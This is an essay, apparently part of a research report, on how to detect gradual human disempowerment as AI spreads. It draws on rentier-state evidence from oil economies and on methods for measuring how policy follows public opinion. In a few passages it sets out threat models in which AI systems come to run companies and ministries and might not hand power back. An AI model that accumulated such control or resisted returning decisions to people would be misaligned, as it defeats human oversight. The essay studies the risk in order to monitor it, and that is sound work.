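The model has an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has a single member, social choice theorists call the member a dictator. The end state doesn't require an AI, since a junta of three generals could reach it, so an auditor would need to know who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left. A board of five people who all work for an autocrat would score perfectly on a test of whether its members are human.

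Moon and Boudreaux want governments to set minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, the military and critical infrastructure, and to check regularly whether they could still return decisions to humans if they had to. In a June 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gave three reasons why a loss of human power might be permanent. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of decisions would be costly.

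He suggested watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system controls. These measures could change years before tax revenue does. A welfare office could hand nearly all its decisions to software while taxes on wages still funded the state and policy still matched the polls.

The model would be much harder to apply to a whole government than to a licensing board. A majority in parliament formally decides the budget, but party leaders, treasury officials and the state's lenders may all be able to block it, and political scientists have long argued about who really decides. In June Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model.

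#### The AI Power Disparity Index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues proposed an index to track power between groups of people as AI spreads. They start with four groups: academia, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and government. For each pair of groups, the index would describe A's power over B in six parts: A's resources, how A uses them, which aspects of B's behavior A can affect, how much A can change the probability that B acts in a certain way, what A gives up to use its influence, and what B gives up to comply.

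Suppose a group of AI companies wants a law that speeds up permits for data centers. Its resources are money and expertise, its means is lobbying, and the behavior in question is whether the government passes the law. If lobbying raises the chance of passage from 30 to 50 percent, the degree of power is 20 percentage points. Four groups have 12 such relations, counting each direction separately, which makes 72 entries even without dividing the technology sector into large and small companies.

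Tax and spending data don't show how much influence companies have over ministers or what that influence costs them. Opinion data don't either, but they overlap with one part of the index, the degree of civil society's power over government. This is very close to what political scientists call responsiveness, so the index would need the estimates that sceptics distrust. The index would also measure the competing influence of companies. Public opinion might affect policy as much as it did ten years earlier while the influence of AI companies had tripled.

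Kim and colleagues haven't built the index. They concentrate on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps for constructing an index in a handbook by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's research center. For the other steps, they recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. The experts would include people from technology companies, who would help decide how to measure those companies' power. Anonymity would stop them from dominating a meeting, but they would still have an interest in the result.

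The index is also designed to measure only the power held by people. If AI systems ended up running both the technology companies and the ministries, roughly the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, the index might show a strong technology sector without showing that no person was in charge of it.

#### What the fiscal-dependence side can answer

The complaint about useful automation applies most strongly to measures of AI adoption. It also applies to a government's dependence on labor taxes, which falls whenever machines replace paid work, whether or not people object. It applies less to responsiveness, which could fall or hold steady regardless of who uses AI or for what.

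Kulveit and colleagues also asked for measures of AI's role in lawmaking, so they have no reason to oppose agency audits. But their side has one advantage over the sceptics because tax and spending accounts go back decades in dozens of countries. An audit that began in 2027 would have no earlier data for comparison, and officials might already have delegated a great deal to AI by the time it showed a trend.

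### Predictions and the five questions

No author in this debate has written down a full set of predictions, so the table below shows what each view implies if AI automates much of the work.

| View | Labor-tax dependence | Responsiveness | Social spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal-dependence view | Falls as automation spreads | Falls some years later, possibly after a volatile period in which governments give in to whoever presses hardest | Education suffers first; other benefits depend on how much rulers fear unrest |
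| Institutional view | Falls as well | Continues on its earlier trend | Rises if voters want compensation, and falls if they elect parties that oppose it |
| Measurement sceptics | Falls, without showing who decides | Could hold steady while AI shapes the options, or fall for unrelated reasons | Could go either way without showing whether people had lost influence |

The three views agree about labor-tax dependence, though economists who expect the labor share to hold up would dispute the whole column. A fall in it would therefore confirm that automation had reached the treasury and would do nothing to settle the argument. The fiscal-dependence and institutional views part clearly only over responsiveness, which is also the hardest of the three to measure. Five questions divide them:

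1. **Does the source of revenue change how a government behaves?** The fiscal-dependence view needs the answer to be yes even where institutions are strong. The institutional view can accept a yes for weak states, as long as strong ones carry on as before. Oil money is the best evidence available, because it changes a state's revenue without replacing its people.
2. **Can anyone measure responsiveness well enough to see it change?** Researchers need polls on the same issues that governments decide, and the polls cover only issues that somebody thought to ask about. If AI kept an option off the agenda, it might never reach a questionnaire either.
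3. **Do tax shares track dependence?** A government could collect little from wages and still need soldiers, officials or the goodwill of citizens who own shares.
4. **What does social spending mean?** Since a larger benefit could reflect either influence or dependence, knowing who could cancel it, and how easily, would help more than knowing its size.
5. **Can anyone attribute a change to AI?** An aging population raises spending on pensions, a new parliament can rewrite the tax code, and party conflict can block popular laws. All three were happening before AI could do much paid work, and a few rich countries observed for a few years may be too little data to separate its effect from theirs.

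## What oil-funded states and windfall revenue show

Oil gives a government money it doesn't have to raise from its citizens. If the fiscal-dependence view is right, governments funded by oil should serve their citizens worse than similar governments funded by taxes. Researchers have tested this for more than twenty years and still disagree about part of the answer.

Hardly any studies of oil and windfall revenue have measured responsiveness itself, because few oil states have long records of opinion polls. Cross-country studies mostly use a democracy score, which rates how a country chooses its leaders and how far it limits their power. Studies that compare towns measure corruption, public services or attendance at meetings. A democracy score would also miss the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because elections continue in it. So a fall in the score after an oil discovery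 supports the fiscal-dependence view, but a steady score is only weak evidence against it.

### The theory of the rentier state

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. As Ross (2001) recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Mahdavy meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. A rent is the amount by which income exceeds the cost of production, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 earns a rent of $60. Hazem Beblawi added two conditions in a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. The rents must go directly to the state, and only a few people can take part in earning them, while everyone else distributes or spends them.

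The best-known mechanism in the theory is low taxation. A government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little are less likely to demand a say. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after oil arrived. In Jordan, Laurie Brand found that pressure for representation grew in the 1980s as foreign aid and remittances from workers abroad declined. John Waterbury disputed the mechanism, arguing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but that the revolts never turned into pressure for democracy.

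Governments can use patronage to keep people from organizing. They hand out jobs, contracts and subsidies, and may pay for clubs and associations so that independent ones never form. Scholars of Mexico argue that the oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule there. It's less clear how deliberate this usually is. Kiren Chaudhry thought that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s set out to depoliticize their people, while Ruth First saw no consistent policy of that kind in Libya.

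The third mechanism is repression. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford more soldiers and police. In the 1990s, for instance, the Republic of Congo's government used an oil boom to build up the armed forces and train a special presidential guard.

Ross also offers an explanation based on schooling and jobs rather than government revenue. Some modernization theorists argue that economic growth leads to democracy by giving people more schooling and more specialized jobs, which make them better at organizing and give them bargaining power against elites. Growth from oil may provide neither. If this explanation is right, AI could weaken citizens by removing the jobs that give them bargaining power, even in a country that still raised most of its revenue from taxes on wages.

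### What happens to democracy when a country has oil

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using this equation:

$$\text{Regime}_{i,t} = a + b_1\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\log(\text{Income}_{i,t-5}) + b_4\text{Islam}_i + b_5\text{OECD}_i + b_6\text{Regime}_{i,t-5} + \text{year effects}$$

Regime is the democracy score of country $i$ in year $t$, from 0 to 10. Oil and Minerals are exports of fuel and of other minerals as a percentage of GDP, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks long-standing members of that organization. The equation predicts a score from conditions five years earlier, so any change in oil comes before the change in politics. The year effects account for events that affected every country, such as the end of the Cold War.

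Ross estimated $b_1$ at about −0.035. At that value, fuel exports worth 45 percent of GDP, roughly the level of Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, lowered a country's predicted score by about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a slightly larger effect for the same share of GDP. Food and other farm exports had no negative effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private owners.

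Ross predicted greater damage to democracy in poorer countries. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income per head had been $800, but by 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. He thought this matched the lack of visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain and the United States. However, the pattern comes largely from the form of the equation, in which the same oil field makes up a smaller share of a richer economy, and not from a separate comparison of rich and poor oil states.

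To test the mechanisms, Ross added a measure of each one to the equation and checked how much the effect of oil shrank. It shrank by 17 percent when he added the share of revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income and profits, by 7 percent when he added government consumption, and by 6 percent when he added military spending. These reductions can't simply be summed, but even their total would be less than a third of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. He concluded that people respond to a tax increase at once or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with the historical argument that rulers and taxpayers built parliaments through centuries of bargaining.

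A more serious problem appears in a footnote in the article. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, a method known as fixed effects, oil no longer had a significant effect. This method removes every difference between countries that stays constant over time, and Kuwait differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. Those other differences may have caused the apparent effect of oil.

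In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, using data on natural resources and democracy from 1800 to 2006. Of the 53 countries they classed as reliant on resources, eight became less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their regressions didn't show a resource curse either, and some suggested that oil had helped democracy.

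#### When the money moved to governments

In the main reply, *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and pointed out that most of the years it covers provide little evidence about oil's effects. No country produced $100 worth of oil per head until 1918, and only four did in 1949. More importantly, a few international companies kept most of the rents from oil in the developing world until the late 1960s. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the oil fields or forced companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving governments more revenue, the harm should begin around then.

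Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, and five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per head count as producers. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, which is why Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil hindered democracy when they looked at those states alone. But countries without oil moved further toward democracy, and faster. Andersen and Ross compared looking only at oil states to judging a treatment without a control group.

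The size of the effect is much less certain. Andersen and Ross, using fixed effects and a scale from 0 to 100, estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's score over five years by one point if the change began in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explained only about 3 percent of the variation in scores among oil producers. Andersen and Ross also said they couldn't prove that nationalization was the cause. Democratization spread through much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, and oil money may have mattered more once many dictators faced pressure to give up power.

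I would put this in AI terms as follows, since the episode separates two things that usually arrive together.

Oil was earning large profits in these countries before the 1970s, but democracy seems to have suffered only once the state collected them. AI profits that stay with companies would leave a government as reliant on taxing wages as before. If the parallel holds, the danger from government revenue begins when the state taxes those profits heavily, as it would under proposals like the token tax. Leaving the profits untaxed has obvious drawbacks too, because the government would have less to spend on citizens and the companies would have more to spend on influence.

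#### Earned and unearned revenue

Most of these studies measured the value of a country's oil, although the theory is about where government revenue comes from. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, used a new data set on revenue to test the theory more directly, covering 1990 to 2010 and about 155 countries in most of their tests. Older data sets often counted the corporate tax on an oil company as tax and its royalties as non-tax revenue. Prichard and colleagues treated both as unearned, because a government can collect either without bargaining with the public. They defined tax reliance as

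$$\text{tax reliance} = \frac{\text{non-resource tax revenue}}{\text{non-resource tax revenue} + \text{non-tax revenue}}$$

A government that collected 10 percent of GDP in ordinary taxes and 15 percent from oil would have a tax reliance of 40 percent, even if it recorded half of the oil money as tax.

In 29 countries, taxes averaged less than 60 percent of government revenue. Only three of them, Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste, averaged at least 50 out of 100 for democracy, a lenient standard. In the main statistical models, a country with Nigeria's level of non-tax revenue (22 percent of GDP) would in the long run score 31 to 43 points lower for democracy than an otherwise similar country with Senegal's (1.5 percent). The chance of a transition to democracy was 4.2 percent with very little non-tax revenue and 1.6 percent when it reached 10 percent of GDP.

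These effects are large, but they depend on the method, and plain fixed-effects models gave no significant result. Prichard and colleagues reply that the theory is about the long-run level of unearned revenue, so comparisons of year-to-year changes will tend to miss its effect. That is plausible, but accepting it means relying on the comparisons most exposed to hidden differences between countries.

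The same tests complicate the use of labor-tax dependence as a warning sign. Unearned revenue was associated with less democracy, but ordinary tax revenue had no consistent relationship with it. The estimated effect of taxes was positive, negative or too small to detect, depending on the model. So a country whose wage-tax revenue shrank with nothing to replace it may have less to fear than one where the same decline came with a large inflow of AI revenue, even though the first would be poorer.

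The reclassification also matters for tracking AI revenue. Standard accounts would record a tax on an AI company's profits together with taxes on other companies, so the growth of a new kind of unearned revenue could go unnoticed in the published totals. Someone would have to separate it for each country and year, as the data set that Prichard and colleagues used does for oil and other resources, mainly with the help of International Monetary Fund reports.

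#### Does it matter whether a country was already democratic?

Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil keeps autocracies from changing but has no average effect on democracies. In the journal version of the revenue study, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), Prichard, Salardi and Segal attribute the resource curse mainly to oil rather than other minerals, because governments are better at turning oil into revenue. But they also report that resource wealth works against democracy in democracies as well as in autocracies. The two conclusions about democracies can't both be right as general rules, and the difference matters for AI because most of its early income would go to countries that already hold free elections.

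*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) estimates the effect of oil separately for 12 countries, using a technique called synthetic control. It compares each country with a weighted blend of countries without oil shocks, chosen to match that country before its discovery. Suppose a country scored 60 for democracy before it found oil, and a blend of 70 percent of one country and 30 percent of another also scored 60. If the blend later reached 80 while the oil country reached only 65, the estimated effect of oil would be −15 points.

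The long-run effect was negative in most of the 12 countries, but Masi and Ricciuti found no harm in those that had been highly democratic beforehand. Twelve countries, only some of them strong democracies, are too few to settle the matter, but this result is the most relevant to rich countries with AI income.

Smith (2013) examined major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been resource-rich. Income per head rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. It is a reason not to treat good social statistics as proof that citizens still have influence.

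Latin America doesn't fit the general pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil. Dunning argues that oil money reduces the need to tax the rich, so the rich in very unequal countries have less reason to fear democracy. AI would probably not help in this way, because oil in these countries mostly belongs to the state, while taxes on AI would fall on some of the richest people in the world.

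Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies. It found a negative link between oil and democracy overall. The link was too large to dismiss, but it varied by region and with a country's institutions. The same seems true of later work. There is decent evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but rather weak evidence that it ruins established democracies.

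### What officials and citizens do with money nobody paid in

Towns in the same country share a constitution, courts and parties, so comparing them removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Researchers can also look more closely at what officials do when money arrives and what citizens then ask of them.

Brazil's federal government gives its towns grants that jump at fixed population thresholds. A town with 10,189 people gets noticeably more than one with 10,188, although the two are otherwise alike. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues compared towns just above and just below these thresholds. They measured corruption using federal audits of towns chosen by lottery. A 10 percent increase in grants made auditors several percentage points more likely to find corruption. Larger grants also led to less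 educated candidates for mayor.

In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian towns that received oil royalties. Much of the oil was offshore, so it brought revenue to town governments but had little effect on the local economy. Towns with more oil reported spending more on public services, but residents did not get the full value of that money. Household surveys and official records showed much smaller improvements than the spending implied, and in some areas none.

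Neither study compares windfalls with taxes, so their results could mean that towns waste extra money of any kind. Luis Martínez compared oil royalties with property taxes in the same Colombian municipalities. Royalties moved with the world price of oil, and property tax receipts rose when the authorities updated a town's land register. Extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services considerably more than the same amount of royalties did. Extra royalties also led to more disciplinary cases against mayors and other senior officials. A town whose land register is updated may also be getting a better-run administration, which could explain part of the gap. But these towns had elected mayors and free local elections, so the result is closer to the AI case than any evidence from the Gulf.

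*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) reports an experiment on whether taxes change citizens' behavior, carried out in a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where almost nobody had paid property tax. The provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods to send tax collectors to. Where collectors went, the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. The share of people who attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government also rose, by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent.

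Weigel's result supports the oldest part of the theory, that people who have to pay taxes want a say in government. Most people in the taxed neighborhoods still didn't pay, so a visit from the collector may have mattered more than the payment. If so, the effect could be weaker in rich countries, where employers deduct income tax from wages. The experiment shows citizens speaking up, which helps them only if the government responds.

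For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran a public awareness campaign with nearly 1,900 people in an Indonesian district. She led some to see the district's budget as tax money and others to see it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were keener to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. But the gap largely closed when people learned how the government was spending the money, because the windfall group then cared about misuse as well.

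In survey experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues found that people were as ready to hold the government to account for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes (*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, 2019). The result may differ from Congo's because being asked in a survey to think about taxes is much milder than having a tax collector at the door. Or people in Ghana and Uganda may already have regarded the oil as theirs.

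The studies of officials fit the fiscal-dependence view better than the studies of citizens do. Windfalls seem to make local government worse in places with working elections. Whether citizens care less about money that didn't come from their taxes depends on what they know about it and who they think owns it, and a government can influence both. If a country published what it earned from AI and where the money went, its voters might watch that money as closely as taxpayers do.

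### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil corrupts governments. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and had given women and men the vote by 1913, so it had been a mass democracy for more than half a century when drillers found a large oil field in 1969. By then it also had a capable civil service and a tax system that reached nearly everybody. The state took most of the oil money. Today the marginal tax rate on oil companies' profits is 78 percent, and the state also owns stakes in the fields.

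Norway then took the more unusual step of saving its oil income. Parliament created a wealth fund in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. The state's net income from oil goes into the fund, which invests only abroad to avoid overheating the economy at home. Since 2001 a fiscal rule has limited what the government may take out, on average over time, to the fund's expected real return. The government first estimated this return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

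Suppose the fund holds 10,000 and the government spends 1,500 a year. The rule lets the government take 300 from the fund, so it has to raise the other 1,200 from taxes and similar sources. If the price of oil doubles and the state's annual oil revenue rises from 500 to 1,000, all of the extra 500 goes into the fund. This raises next year's allowance by only 15, or 1 percent of spending, so a good year for oil doesn't let the finance minister ignore taxpayers.

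The fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Norwegian budget, and Norwegians pay high income taxes and a 25 percent sales tax on most goods. The rule lets governments take more in a bad year, as they did during the 2020 pandemic. It has lasted because most parties support it.

Norway refutes the claim that a state with large resource income must neglect its people. It also supports the institutional view that institutions in place before the money arrives can determine what happens to it.

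But Norway doesn't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its taxpayers, because it chose to keep collecting most of its budget from its own residents. The fiscal-dependence view would predict the decent government that Norway has. Norway was also never as dependent on oil as the Gulf monarchies. In Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's GDP and 34 percent of Saudi Arabia's. And because Norway has long had the top democracy score, the score couldn't have shown a slight decline in how closely policy followed public opinion.

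Alaska, by contrast, still holds competitive elections, though it abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund since 1982. This is limited evidence that governments stay responsive without relying on income tax, because Alaskans also pay federal income tax and have federal courts to protect their rights.

A government worried about AI income could copy the Norwegian rule by saving taxes on AI companies in a fund and spending only the return. This would work as long as taxes on people's earnings covered the rest of the budget. Norway could save its oil money because Norwegians kept working. If AI replaced a large part of wages, a government that saved its AI income would be unable to pay its bills, and spending the income would remove the discipline the rule is meant to provide.

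### How well oil stands in for AI

Under Beblawi's definition, few countries would become rentier states through AI alone. The definition requires income that comes from abroad and goes directly to the government, as oil money does, but AI companies sell a great deal to customers at home, and most of their income would reach the state through taxes. AI clearly meets only his condition that few people take part in earning the money, and it could meet that condition better than oil does.

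Some differences between oil and AI mean that AI could do more harm than the oil record suggests. The biggest, which Drago and Laine stress, is that oil adds revenue without replacing people's work, whereas AI could bring in revenue by replacing it. No oil state has experienced both a windfall and the replacement of its people's work by the source of that windfall.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may come closest to being states that don't need their citizens' labor, because foreigners without political rights do most of the work. Their governments give citizens generous benefits but little political say. Not all oil states are generous, however. Oman spends heavily on its people and Equatorial Guinea doesn't, a difference that Eibl and Hertog attribute to how much rulers fear an uprising.

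Oil is also too mild a benchmark because its price sometimes collapses, and rulers then have to turn back to their taxpayers, as Jordan's did when its foreign money dried up. Drago and Laine are probably too confident that AI income won't run out, since an AI company can lose its market within a few years, but a government has less reason to plan for AI stopping than for its oil running out.

Other differences make oil too pessimistic a guide to AI. Much of the evidence comes from countries that were already autocracies when the money arrived, where oil mostly kept government from improving. AI income would go largely to established democracies, where the question is whether it would make government worse. Oil did no harm in the strong democracies that Masi and Ricciuti studied, although none of them faced a fall in demand for labor.

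A government that exports its oil can let the rest of the economy decay because the buyers live abroad. By contrast, AI companies that sell to local households and businesses need customers with money to spend, so the companies and the treasury have some interest in how those customers are doing. This interest would weaken if AI companies began selling mostly to one another or to governments.

The effect of private ownership is harder to predict. A finance minister who depends on five AI companies has to bargain with them, and may find taxing them harder than selling oil from a state-owned field. That could keep unearned revenue low and the state dependent on its citizens for longer. It could also make the government responsive to the companies rather than to its citizens. Oil states offer little guidance, because in most of them the biggest payer to the government is a company it controls.

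These are reasons not to apply the numbers from the oil studies to AI. The Nigeria and Senegal comparison implies that each extra percentage point of GDP in unearned revenue lowers a country's democracy score by about 1.5 to 2.1 points out of 100 in the long run. If taxes on AI companies brought a rich democracy an extra 8 percent of GDP, the same slope would predict a fall of 12 to 17 points. No established rich democracy has fallen that far because it found oil, so the prediction is probably far too high for the effect of the revenue alone. It also leaves out the effect of people losing their work, for which there is no comparable estimate.

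The towns in Brazil and Colombia are probably a better guide to early symptoms, since they held elections as usual before and after the money came. The extra money from outside brought corruption and services worth less than they cost.

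## How the link between public opinion and policy is measured

To estimate responsiveness, researchers need a record of what people wanted, a record of what the government did, and a rule for comparing them. The choice of rule can reverse the conclusion. For example, Lax and Phillips found that state policies were highly responsive to public opinion but matched majority opinion only half the time.

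### One proposal at a time

The most direct method starts with a list of proposed changes that pollsters have asked about. For each proposal, researchers record the share of people in favor and whether the government adopted it within a few years. Then they fit a line through the results:

$$\Pr(\text{adopted}_i) = a + b \times \text{support}_i$$

The coefficient $b$ measures responsiveness. If $b$ is 0.5, a change that 80 percent of people support is 30 percentage points more likely to pass than one that 20 percent support, because 0.5 × 60 = 30. If $b$ is zero, popular changes are no more likely to pass than unpopular ones.

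The intercept $a$ is the chance that a proposal with no support passes. Hardly any such proposals exist, but $a$ sets the height of the line, and a low line means the system favors the status quo. Suppose $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.5. A proposal then passes 15 percent of the time with 20 percent support, 30 percent of the time with 50 percent support, and 45 percent of the time with 80 percent support. It would need 90 percent support to have an even chance of passing.

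These made-up numbers turn out to be close to real ones. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposed changes in US national policy. Changes that narrow majorities wanted happened about 30 percent of the time, and changes that 80 percent of people wanted happened about 43 percent of the time. (Most readers know the study for its claims about the influence of the rich.)

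Gridlock would lower the whole line, because fewer proposals of every kind would pass. Gradual disempowerment should flatten it, because popular proposals would lose their advantage over unpopular ones. Anyone who tracked only the success rate of popular proposals would confuse the two. Severe gridlock can also flatten the line, since a parliament that passed nothing would have a slope of zero even without AI.

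The size of $b$ also depends on what a researcher compares. When Matsusaka pooled all the state legislators' votes in his data, the slope was 1.08, so one extra percentage point of support in a district was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. When he compared only legislators voting on the same law in the same chamber, the slope was mostly between 2.5 and 3.2. Both results are correct, but the larger one describes how legislators from different districts split over a given law, while the smaller one also reflects differences between laws. A slope from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for a study that makes a different comparison, even if both researchers call it responsiveness.

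#### Europe

Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov applied the method to 31 countries in *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (2018). They searched cross-national surveys from 1998 to 2013 for questions about specific policies and found 20 they could use. Then they worked out each country's law at the time of the survey. For smoking in bars, a country with no ban scored 0, one that exempted small bars scored 1, and one with a complete ban scored 2.

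Policies with more public support were much more likely to be in place, but the strength of the link varied a lot by issue. It was strong for adoption by same-sex couples and for sending soldiers to Afghanistan, and negative for banning plastic waste from landfills.

Countries differed much less than issues did. Norway, one of the 31 countries, had a slope that looked much like the others', as the institutional view would predict. This isn't strong evidence, because with at most 20 policies per country, the statistical model pulls each country's estimate toward the average and could easily miss a modest difference.

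A more basic problem is that the study compares opinion and law at the same moment, so it can't show which came first. Some people may have come to like a smoking ban after living with one. Rasmussen and colleagues accept that influence can flow in both directions. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states much more influence over culture. A government that was very good at persuading its citizens to like its laws would have a steep slope in such a study, even though its citizens had little influence.

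### Siding with the majority

Congruence is simpler to calculate. Researchers check whether a majority wanted each policy and whether that policy exists, then count how often the two match.

A government can score high on congruence by coincidence. Suppose there are 20 proposals, ten with 55 percent support and ten with 85 percent. Government A never looks at a poll, but its ministers happen to share most of the public's preferences, and it adopts eight from each group. The majority gets its way on 16 of the 20, so congruence is 80 percent. Responsiveness is zero, because the more popular proposals were no more likely to be adopted.

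Government B follows the polls but is very cautious. It adopts one of the ten proposals with 55 percent support and seven of the ten with 85 percent. Its slope is 2, since 30 extra points of support raise the chance of adoption by 60 points. But the majority gets its way on only 8 of the 20 proposals, or 40 percent.

Something like Government B's pattern appeared in the US states in 2014. Hare and Monogan (2018), in *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, studied seven policies on immigration and health. In every state, most people opposed giving driver's licenses to undocumented immigrants, yet ten states gave them. Nine of those ten were among the 15 states where the idea was least unpopular. State policy on this issue was therefore responsive to differences in opinion between states, but incongruent with majority opinion in those ten.

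In Matsusaka's referendum data, the slope was a poor predictor of congruence. Legislators had sided with their district's majority 80 percent of the time on laws that voters later approved and 49 percent of the time on laws that voters repealed, yet the slope was steeper for the repealed laws. Across 66 combinations of a law and a chamber, the slope explained less than 1 percent of the variation in congruence.

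Congruence also depends heavily on which proposals are counted. If a majority opposes 60 percent of them, a government that adopts nothing matches majority opinion 60 percent of the time. Rasmussen and colleagues found that European policy matched the majority's view in 63 percent of cases, but the rate ranged by issue from 7 percent for warning labels on alcohol bottles to 100 percent for soldiers in Afghanistan. Swapping a few issues could move the average by several points.

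For a test of disempowerment, Government A is the worrying case, even though someone who only wanted good laws would rather live under it.

#### What people in small states think

Hare and Monogan had about 1,000 survey answers per question for the whole United States. Wyoming has less than 0.2 percent of the population, so perhaps two of those answers came from there. They filled the gap with a technique called multilevel regression and poststratification, which works as follows:

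1. They used all the answers to estimate how support for a policy varied with race, sex, education, age and region, along with the state's presidential vote and its share of religious conservatives.
2. They predicted the level of support for every type of person in every state, for example white women over 65 with college degrees in Wyoming.
3. They averaged these predictions, weighting each type by its numbers in the census.

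This method works well enough that most studies of the states now rely on it. But its estimate of opinion in a small state is largely a prediction based on the demographics of the state's residents. Hare and Monogan didn't use occupation to make their predictions. If AI turned accountants against their state's policies but didn't change nurses' views, estimates like these would capture the change only partly, through education. Anyone who wants to use them as a warning about AI should probably add occupation first.

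### Budgets that move opinion back

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He and Stuart Soroka extended the idea to the United States, Britain and Canada in a book, *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). Their model deals with spending, and it has two parts:

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

$$\Delta P_t = c + \gamma R_{t-1} + \text{other influences}$$

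$P^*_t$ is how much the public wants the government to spend on something in year $t$, and $P_t$ is how much it does spend. The gap between them, $R_t$, is how much more spending the public wants. In the second equation, the change in spending depends on the previous year's gap. The coefficient $\gamma$ is responsiveness, and $c$ is budget growth that happens regardless of opinion.

Suppose the public wants to spend 100 on health and the government spends 80, leaving a gap of 20. With $\gamma$ at 0.25 and $c$ at zero, the government raises spending by 5 the next year, to 85. The gap is now 15, so the following increase is 3.75. Demand for more spending falls every year, although the public still wants to spend 100.

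Surveys rarely ask people how much the government should spend, since few could answer. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount, and researchers subtract the percentage who say too much from the percentage who say too little. The result measures the gap between current spending and what people want, rather than the level of spending they want. Falling demand for more health spending might therefore mean that people have turned against public health care, or that the government has just given them the increase they wanted.

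The model helps test for disempowerment because researchers can separately estimate how the government responds to the public and how the public responds to the government. If $\gamma$ dropped to zero, the gap in the example would stay at 20 for as long as people kept wanting 100, and polls would show the same unmet demand year after year. If people stopped noticing what the government spent, their answers would stop reacting to budgets, and even a finance minister who wanted to follow public opinion would have no useful signal to follow.

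Tracking opinion and policy over time gives better evidence about cause and effect than comparing them at a single point. Soroka and Wlezien found that budgets tended to follow changes in opinion, whereas future changes in budgets did little to predict current opinion, as they would if politicians were building public support before they acted.

#### Friction

In *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (2012), Wlezien and Soroka compared spending across many countries to see whether institutions strengthen or weaken the link between opinion and policy. As Rasmussen and colleagues summarize the results, spending followed opinion more closely where the executive had less discretion, and proportional electoral systems could weaken the link. Political scientists often explain such differences by friction, meaning that every party, chamber or president whose consent a government needs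 can slow a popular change. Friction can also stop an unpopular change, so it isn't obvious whether it should strengthen or weaken the link overall.

Rasmussen and colleagues found only one of these effects in their own data. Predicted congruence was 57 percent in countries with two parliamentary chambers and 69 percent in countries with one. They suggest that the 2012 study may have reached a different result because it included fewer postcommunist countries. Another explanation they offer is that laws in force come later in policymaking than the government agendas some other studies examine, so opposing effects have more chances to cancel out.

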